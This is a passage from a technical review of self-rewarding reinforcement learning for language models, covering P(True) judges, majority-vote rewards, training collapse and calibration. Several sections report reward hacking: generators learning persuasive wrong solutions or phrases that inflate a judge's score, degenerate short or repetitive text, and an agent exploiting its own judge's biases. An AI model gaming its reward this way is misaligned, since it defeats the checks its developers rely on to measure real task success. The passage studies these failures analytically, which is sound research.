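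With a live judge, the rising reward could reflect more persuasive solutions or a more lenient judge. Scoring a fixed set of old solutions with the new weights would help distinguish these explanations, but Rentschler and Roberts don't report such a test. Their frozen judges provide some evidence, since accuracy peaked and then began to decline with two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. A frozen judge can't become more lenient, so persuasive wrong answers are probably enough to cause the decline.

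### More judges, or a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts then used four judges: the live model and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their log p(Yes) values. It rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

This result is worse for judge ensembles than it may seem. With log p as the reward, a very low probability from one judge already pulls the average far down, yet training still found patterns that most of the judges scored highly. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

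Giving the judge the correct answers to some of the training problems worked much better. For those problems, the judge's prompt included the correct answer before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10% of the problems, and degraded only slightly when it saw answers to 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few are enough. Suppose that, without the true answer, the judge gives an honest right solution 0.95 and a persuasive wrong one 0.99. The wrong one leads by ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.04. With the true answer in view, the judge gives the right solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.001, so the wrong one trails by 6.9. If the judge sees the true answer on 1% of problems, the average advantage of persuasive wrong solutions is

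0.99 × 0.04 − 0.01 × 6.9 ≈ −0.03

The generator has no information about which problems have a true answer attached, so it can't limit its persuasive wrong solutions to the others. With p as the reward instead of log p, the same figures give 0.99 × 0.04 − 0.01 × 0.99, or about +0.03, so the reward would favor the wrong solutions. If 10% of problems had answers attached, neither reward would favor them. The logarithm's steepness near zero can distort training in other ways, but it may be an advantage here.

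Early stopping also avoids the collapse, but picking the right moment requires labelled validation problems. Both remedies that worked therefore need some true answers.

### What training on a majority vote does

Researchers have studied some related rewards in more detail than P(True). *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests five rewards that a model can compute without an answer key. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) None of the five involves asking whether an answer is correct, so the results apply to training on P(True) only by analogy.

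One of them is majority vote. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. To see where this leads, suppose training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of text y and π(y) is its probability after training. Combining the two sums gives

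J = −β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

This is largest when π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Training thus multiplies the probability of every text that reaches the majority answer by exp(1/β), leaves the others as they are, and rescales the total to 1. If p is the starting probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

p′ = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, and β is 1. One full update raises the wrong answer's probability to 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6), or 64%, and lowers the right one's to 18%. After two more updates, they are at 93% and 3%. He et al. call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on whichever answer was already most likely, regardless of whether it is right.

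A real training step moves the model only part of this distance, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single MATH problems, the majority answer to one problem rose from 13% of samples to 39% after ten steps and 99.8% after fifty. In a similar experiment with a confidence reward, training changed the correctness of the model's most probable answer on only 3 of 25 problems.

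But sharpening can't be the whole explanation when a model trains on many problems. After majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 68.1% of the time, while the starting model's majority vote over 1,024 answers was right 50.8% of the time. If training had only made the starting model's most common answer to each problem more likely, accuracy should have stopped near 50.8%. The most common answer must have changed on some problems, presumably because training on one problem affected the answers to others.

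### The same formula with P(True)

P(True) need not favour the most common answer, so training on it doesn't necessarily sharpen the model in this sense. The formula still applies if the judge is frozen. When the reward is log p(Yes), exp(r/β) equals p(Yes) raised to the power k, where k = 1/β. With k = 1, training makes the model write answers as if it sampled one verdict from the judge for each answer and kept only the answers that got a "Yes". With k = 3, it is as if the judge were sampled three times and all three verdicts had to be "Yes".

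Here is what this does with the flawed score from the best-of-N example, where 30% of answers are right but wrong answers get most of the very highest scores:

| k | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy (%) | 30 | 48 | 56 | 31 | 5 |

The score rises throughout training, while accuracy first improves and then collapses, even though the judge stays the same. At first, training mostly removes answers that score 0.2, which are usually wrong. Later, it favors answers that score 0.99 over those that score 0.8, and in that range the higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. Rentschler and Roberts's loss has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training longer has roughly the same effect as increasing k.

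The table also shows why good early results say little about a long run. At k = 3 this judge looks like a success.

### Five rewards, five declines

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competition sets. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on the true answers. The vote reward then kept rising while test accuracy fell, along with the share of individual rewards that agreed with the answer key. The other four rewards measure how confident the model is while writing an answer, and they failed in different ways:

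| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from evenly spread | Gradual decline |
| Text probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Probable tokens on average | Repetitive text |
| Negative token entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |

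These failures follow from the formulas. Each extra token lowers a product of probabilities, so short answers score higher. An average doesn't penalize length, so a model can raise it by padding an answer with predictable repetition. The repeated final answers in Rentschler and Roberts' run look similar, but there the repetition raised the reward by influencing the judge's score.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. A small drift penalty delayed the collapse under majority vote by only about 40 steps. Training collapsed within 180 steps when the vote was over 32 answers, but lasted the whole pass through the data when it was over 8 or fewer, so a more reliable vote didn't make training more stable. With the most stable settings combined, training collapsed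 at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The starting model also made a large difference. With majority-vote rewards, agreement with the answer key fell to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version. The step at which one model collapses is therefore a poor guide to when another will.

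### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, using majority vote. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Every run lasted 600 steps, so longer training can't explain the difference.

However, small training sets didn't keep the reward accurate. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, so the reward no longer tracked correctness on the training problems, yet the model's accuracy on two competition sets still improved. They attribute this to the model learning a few isolated answers, which barely changes its behavior elsewhere. The trained model's divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 with 32 random problems and about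 twice that with 512.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific mechanism. Suppose every problem has two possible answers. The model's preference on problem i, measured in log-odds, is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v shifts all problems toward the same answer, and λ is the strength of this shared effect. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives some from every problem. If half of the problems lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. A chance imbalance can break this balance, and it then grows as long as enough problems are still undecided. With three answers per vote, "undecided" means that the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time.

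More problems give the imbalance more time to grow, because each one takes longer to settle on its own answer. The critical number is roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting preference of 62%, collapse became likely above about 540 problems. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model gave the same answer to every problem.

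Ding also tested a small Transformer that compares two sums of three digits. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding such a parameter made collapse return. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but the formula is a poor predictor of when collapse will occur. In one setting, measurements of the starting network implied no risk, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

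If the mechanism carries over to P(True), the danger could be greater. Under majority vote, problems with different majority answers push a shared parameter in opposite directions. Under P(True), a phrase that makes the judge more likely to reply "Yes" earns more reward on every problem, so the updates don't cancel. Rentschler and Roberts didn't vary the number of problems, so it is unknown whether training on a small set protects against this kind of hacking.

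### Are wrong rewards the cause?

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether wrong votes cause the collapse. Models trained on all the majority-vote labels improved briefly and then collapsed, while training remained stable when every wrong label was removed. The accuracy of the votes fell steadily before the sharp drop in performance, which fits a loop in which wrong answers become more common and then win more votes.

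Removing wrong votes requires an answer key, so it helps identify the problem but isn't a practical fix. Wang and colleagues therefore tried using true answers for 20% of the problems and votes for the rest. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
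| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers where they change the update most | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, their method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference and did not prevent the collapse. Training on that fifth alone worked better than combining it with the votes.

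The method in the third row selects problems by how much the true answer changes the update. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are right and one is wrong in another way. Under standard GRPO, the two right answers get an advantage of −1.29 with the voted label and +1.73 with the true label. If none of the eight is right, the true label gives every answer an advantage of zero, which removes a harmful update but gives the model no correct answer to reinforce. Selecting problems this way requires the true answers in advance, so CARE trains two small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and which corrections matter most. It also discards problems whose votes look unreliable but aren't worth labelling.

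The failure of random labels seems to conflict with Rentschler and Roberts' success with 1%. One likely reason is that their update allows larger corrections, so one firm rejection can outweigh many small errors. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a problem with a true label can't count for much more than one with a wrong vote. Rentschler and Roberts' problems were also much easier, which probably left fewer errors to correct. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and assuming that 1% is enough for harder problems would be risky.

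### A case where self-judging kept working

He et al. also report a more encouraging result from training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. The goal of each puzzle is to write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. With the numbers 3, 7, 8 and 25 and a target of 60, one solution is 25 × 3 − 8 − 7. Each model wrote expressions, judged them and was trained on its own judgments.

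According to the paper's appendix, the reward came from the judge's written verdict, not from P(True). The judge received a list of checks: whether the expression is valid, whether it uses each number exactly once with only permitted operators, and whether its value equals the target. It then wrote "True" or "False" in a box. He and colleagues do not say whether the judge kept its starting weights. A scoring program was probably used only for measurement and for a comparison run, since they plot the model's own reward separately from its agreement with that program. However, their description could also be read to mean that the program supplied the rewards.

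Both models reached higher accuracy than they did with the average log-probability reward. The verdicts' accuracy fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit the judge, then recovered and settled above 50%. The share of expressions that were actually correct kept rising.

The recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence of good judging than it seems, because a judge that always writes "True" also becomes more accurate as the generator improves. If 55% of expressions are right, this judge is 55% accurate. But it would give every answer in a group the same reward, so the model would learn nothing. Since the models kept improving, their verdicts must have contained some useful information.

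He et al. attribute the success to the gap in difficulty between solving a problem and checking an answer. In Countdown, four numbers can be combined in 4! × 4³ × 5, or 7,680, ways, counting every order of the numbers, choice of operators and placement of brackets, though many of these are equivalent. Checking one expression takes three calculations and a look at the numbers used. Lu et al.'s finding that judging helps more with Sudoku than with factual questions also supports this explanation.

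GSM8K has no comparable shortcut. A final answer of 12 can't be checked by itself, so a judge has to follow the working or solve the problem again. It must also understand what the question asks, which is part of solving it. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that checking is easier than solving on GSM8K too, to explain why the choice of judge mattered less than the choice of generator. They didn't measure the difference in difficulty.

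A smaller gap can't fully explain their collapse. Any judge that redid the sum would find the error in the solution that added $15 up as $18, but their judge had to give its verdict in a single step, with no room to calculate. The Countdown judge had a list of checks and could write before giving its verdict. So the difference between the two experiments may come as much from how the judge worked as from the task.

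The Countdown results suggest that even when a check is easy, the judge has to carry it out reliably. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with one judging prompt but not with another that asked for nearly the same checks. The successful prompt also told the judge to reject missing or invalid expressions immediately and not to look for a solution of its own. The instruction-tuned version of the model improved with both prompts, from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%.

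Training for the same number of steps on P(True) in Countdown and on written checks in GSM8K would show how much each difference matters. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because a few lines of code can check its answers perfectly. People are more likely to want a model's own judgment for tasks that no such program can check, and for those tasks the advantage of checking over solving may be much smaller.

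## Does training on its own truth judgments damage a model's calibration?

Training a model on its own truth judgments can damage its calibration in two ways. First, the model's answers change during training, so even a frozen judge may end up scoring texts on which its probabilities are no longer calibrated. Second, a judge that isn't frozen changes too, because the same weights produce both the answers and the judgments. Freezing the judge prevents only the second problem. Fixing the first requires recalibrating the scores on the new answers.

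### When only the answers change

A frozen judge's calibration depends on which texts the model writes. In the earlier example of overconfidence after selection, all answers to easy questions are right and score 0.8. All answers to hard questions are wrong, but a quarter of them still score 0.8.

Training on this score changes nothing on the easy questions, where all answers tie. On the hard ones, it makes the answers scoring 0.8 more common. If these make up a share h of the answers to hard questions, then

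P(right | score 0.8) = 1 / (1 + h)

This is 80% at h = 0.25, 67% at h = 0.5 and 50% at h = 1. Best-of-N causes the same kind of overconfidence only in the answers it selects, whereas training causes it in every answer the model writes.

Training can also make a rare error common. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers include the claim that no other conclusion is logical. The judge gives these answers a probability of 0.95, but only 40% of them are right. They add 0.01 × 0.55, or about 0.006, to the calibration error, which is too small to notice. If training raises their share to 60%, they add 0.33.

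### A test that separates the two causes

Training can change both the judge and the answers it scores, so the current judge's calibration error on current answers combines both effects. To separate them, researchers could save the model's answers to held-out questions before training and have the trained model answer the same questions afterwards. They could then score both sets of answers with the starting weights and again with the trained weights. They would need an answer key, but only to measure calibration error.

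Here is what they might find, with invented figures. Each cell gives the average P(True) and, in brackets, how far it exceeds accuracy.

| Judge | Old answers, 60% right | New answers, 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.60 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.10) |
| Trained weights | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.97 (0.27) |

The top row shows that the new answers alone would add 0.10 to the overconfidence. The left column shows that the change in the judge alone would add 0.15. The remaining 0.02 arises because the trained judge especially overrates the trained model's answers. With a frozen judge, only the top row applies.

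Differences in averages can hide errors that cancel out, so each cell also needs an expected calibration error (ECE). Within-question ranking is worth measuring too, since recalibration can't fix a poor ranking.

None of the experiments described below fills in all four cells for P(True). They provide parts of the answer, mostly with written verdicts.

### What the nearest experiments measured

Rentschler and Roberts found similar accuracy in their live-judge and frozen-judge runs, and they take this as a sign that reinforcement learning has little effect on the quality of the model's judgments. That may be true of how the model ranks answers, but the comparison can't detect a loss of calibration. With log p(Yes) as the reward, doubling every p(Yes) would add ln 2 to every reward, and subtracting the group's average would remove it. For example, two answers scored 0.4 and 0.2 get advantages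 of +0.35 and −0.35, and doubling the scores to 0.8 and 0.4 leaves those advantages unchanged.

The closest thing to a test on old answers involves an agent that plays text games. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, trained Llama-3-8B on games in which it has to find ingredients and cook a meal. After each game, the model read the whole record and judged each of its actions as useful or not. These verdicts became part of the reward, alongside the game's own score. A second version also rewarded the model when the share of actions it judged useful was close to the share of the task it had completed:

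calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |share completed − share judged useful|, 0, 1) − 1

Here "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1. A difference of up to 0.1 gives the full reward of 1, and a difference of 0.6 or more gives −1.

To check the judge itself, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 764 actions from 44 games and had each model judge them. The table gives the percentage of usable evaluations, the accuracy of their verdicts, and each model's own task completion on unseen games.

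| Training reward | Usable evaluations | Verdict accuracy | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6 | 67.3 | 17.2 |
| Game score | 75.0 | 68.1 | 24.5 |
| Game score and own verdicts | 68.2 | 65.9 | 25.6 |
| The same, with calibration reward | 86.4 | 72.3 | 28.9 |

The model was slightly worse at judging this fixed set after training on its own verdicts. Yao and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance. An accuracy based on about 500 verdicts has a standard error of roughly 2 points, and the fall in usable evaluations corresponds to a drop from 35 games to 30.

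The problem was clearer in the games the model played itself. Without the calibration reward, it judged up to 60% of its actions useful, a much higher share than with that reward, although it completed less of the task. This can happen even if the judge stays the same, because training on its verdicts encourages the agent to exploit biases the judge already had. For example, models tend to overvalue checking which items they are carrying, and judged this useful 81% of the time. This command made up 8.5% of the original model's actions, 24.3% after training on its own verdicts, and 14.3% when that training included the calibration reward.

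The calibration reward compares only two totals, so a model could earn it by approving the right number of actions without identifying which were useful. The rise in verdict accuracy to 72.3% suggests that the model also became somewhat better at identifying the useful ones.

Self-judgment can also improve during training. In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents for simulated household tasks and online shopping. The agent writes a strategy, tries to carry it out, and then flags steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped. It receives a reward of up to 1 for completing the task, minus 0.1 for each flagged step. The judging itself is not rewarded. The agent's verdicts agreed with those of GPT-5.5 on 72.6% of steps at the start and 90.1% after 50 training steps, measured over 200 runs each time.

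The later runs contained different steps, however. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 62% of steps at the start and 31% later. This change can't explain the improvement, because agreement rose from 74% to 89% on flagged steps and from about 70% to 91% on the others. But a better agent may produce runs that are easier to judge. Having the starting weights judge the later runs would show how much the judge had improved.

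The small penalty may also have limited the harm from the agent's own mistaken judgments. When Xue and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 1 for a 3-billion-parameter model, its success rate at online shopping fell from 73.4% to 61.8%.

In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers to Countdown puzzles. Early in training it came to reject nearly all wrong answers, but its average self-reward eventually diverged from the average reward given by an exact checking program, and test results were poor. This comparison uses the current judge and its current answers, so it measures the combined effect of changes in the judge and changes in the answers.

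### True answers can cause overconfidence too

A model that becomes overconfident after training on its own judgments might also have become overconfident if trained on correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using correct answers. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own text, rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98.

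They also measured overconfidence, using only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five benchmarks, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, helped by a rise in accuracy from 49.0% to 60.4%. Under the published formula, the overconfidence measure is one part of ECE and can't exceed it. The reported values do exceed it, so they probably averaged the measure over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins, but they held a smaller share of the answers.

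Their explanation is that a reward for right answers is highest when all the probability is on right texts, even if it is all on a single one. The reward doesn't encourage the model to spread its probability when in doubt, and the model can remain just as certain on unfamiliar problems that it gets wrong. This argument applies directly to text probability, but P(True) could behave differently.

Confidence stated in words shows a related pattern. Three studies measured its calibration before and after training on true answers: *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), *RL-ARC* by Lee and Lee (2026), and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026). The table gives the ECE on tasks like those in training ("familiar") and on other kinds of tasks ("new").

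| Study and model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

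Calibration error fell on familiar tasks and rose on new ones in every row. Changes in accuracy explain much of the difference. On familiar tasks, accuracy rose by 5 to 26 points, which brought it closer to the models' high stated confidence. On new tasks, it fell in three rows and rose by at most 4 points in the other two.

Damani and colleagues' model seems to have ended up reporting nearly 100% confidence in every answer. On the training task, its Brier score and error rate were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, which is what a constant confidence of 100% would produce.

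An experiment on P(True) therefore needs a comparison run with true answers before anyone can blame self-judgment for the overconfidence.

### Rewards that favour the true probability

If a model states a probability p that its answer is right and receives p as its reward, it gets the highest reward by stating p = 1, whether or not the answer is right. The same is true if the reward is log p. In Rentschler and Roberts' training, the reward pushes the live judge toward p = 1 only indirectly, through the weights it shares with the generator.

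With a Brier reward, the negative of the Brier loss, the expected reward is instead highest when the model's reported probability p equals the true probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 at p = 0.6, 0.28 at p = 0.8 and 0.40 at p = 1.

But this reward requires knowing whether the answer was right. Suppose the model's own verdict replaces the answer key, and the model says "right" with probability p. The expected loss becomes

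p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1. A model that grades its own forecasts in this way can avoid any loss by always being certain.

Damani and colleagues combined the Brier reward with a reward for correctness. Their model writes an answer, reasons about its uncertainty and states a confidence c. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = z − (c − z)²

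If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = q, where it equals q − q(1 − q) = q². This maximum rises with q, so answers that are more likely to be right can always get a higher expected reward. Without the first term, the model could get the same reward for a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% as for a certainly right answer with a stated confidence of 100%.

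The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't simply replace the Brier term. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 60%, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by writing an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%.

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the remaining text often left the answer uncertain. Training with the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after training on correctness alone. On six new tasks, ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward.

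They also trained a separate classifier to judge the correctness-trained model's answers, leaving that model unchanged. On HotpotQA the classifier's ECE was 0.07, so most of the improvement there didn't require a different reward. On the new tasks its ECE was 0.24, but it ranked answers less well than the model trained with the combined reward, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68. This approach also requires training and running a second large model.

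### The cost in accuracy

Later studies differ on how much the Brier reward lowers accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to training the same model on correctness alone. RL-ARC and CalibSFT are later methods that build on the Brier reward.

| Study and model | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
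| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Brier reward | −0.9 | 0.03 | +2.3 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Brier reward | −2.0 | 0.22 | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | −0.3 | 0.18 | −0.3 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Brier reward | −0.6 | 0.16 | +3.8 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | −0.5 | 0.15 | +4.4 | 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Brier reward | −7.4 | 0.29 | +1.7 | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | −2.8 | 0.25 | +2.8 | 0.19 |
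| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Brier reward | +1.2 | 0.14 | +0.1 | 0.31 |
| | Brier reward after CalibSFT | +3.0 | 0.09 | +1.8 | 0.18 |

The distilled Llama model lost 7.4 points, but the other losses were small, and accuracy on new tasks usually improved. However, ECE on those tasks was still large, at around 0.2, so the calibration transfers only partly.

Ma and colleagues report a clearer loss of accuracy. On their five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 56.5% after training with the Brier reward and 60.4% after training on correctness alone. But the second model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when they asked it to state its confidence, so most of the apparent loss may come from that request rather than the reward.

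They argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. If right answers tend to come with high confidence, training towards more right answers also raises confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method separately rewards the solution tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for how close the stated number is to a target. The target combines the answer's correctness with the share of right answers in its group. The method reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.139 for the Brier reward.

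The confidence reward in this method is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute difference from the target. Suppose 60% of a group's answers are right and the two parts of the target count equally. Right answers then have a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. A model that can't tell them apart minimizes the average absolute difference by always stating 0.8. With squared differences, it would state 0.6. The good results suggest this matters less in practice than in theory, but squared differences would be safer.

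RL-ARC has the model report a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls if the two numbers differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the model's confidence in its reasoning rises. RL-ARC improved calibration and accuracy over the plain Brier reward for all three models, although the calibration gain for Qwen3-8B on familiar tasks was only 0.01.

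Wang and colleagues examine a different obstacle. Before training, the three models they tested stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and reinforcement learning learns only from values the model actually tries. For each possible value, the strength of the update is

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose answers are right 60% of the time, and the model states a probability of 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 60% in the remaining case. The update towards stating 60% has a strength of 0.01 × 0.121, or 0.0012. If the model stated 60% in one case out of five, the strength would be 0.2 × 0.098, or about 0.020, which is 16 times as large.

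CalibSFT therefore fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The training set contains equal numbers of answers for every target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. It learns reasoning only from the right answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with five rewards for accurate confidence, and average ECE fell with all five on both familiar and new tasks.

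### Keeping up with the new answers

These methods also address the first cause of miscalibration, because they fit confidence to the model's current answers. When Ma and colleagues instead trained confidence on answers the current model had not written, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, but an outside judge can score it instead. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its responses for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Training alternates between reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses and accurate predictions, and fine-tuning, which corrects only the predicted scores using the scores GPT-5.4 gave the model's latest responses. Zhang and colleagues repeat this cycle 15 times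 because predictions fitted only at the start would describe responses the model no longer writes.

Agreement with the judge is defined as (1 − average error / 9)², so 1 is perfect. On held-out prompts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 after training on 160 prompts. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. Agreement also rose with two judges not used in training, from 0.59 to 0.67 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.65 to 0.71 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three judges are language models, so the model may have learned to predict errors they share.

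The methods for accurate confidence described here all train a number or verdict that the model writes, not P(True), and they need true outcomes or an outside judge. With those labels, P(True) should be easier to train in one respect. The yes/no loss used for generative verifiers changes the probability directly, so the model doesn't have to try out different numbers before it can learn from them.

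The logarithm is also less of a problem there, and may even be preferable, as long as the loss trains only the verdict and doesn't affect which answer the model writes. If p is P(True) and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the slope of the log loss with respect to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits is p − z, while the slope of the Brier loss is 2(p − z)p(1 − p). For a wrong answer with a P(True) of 0.99, these slopes are 0.99 and 0.02, so the log loss corrects the mistake about 50 times as strongly.
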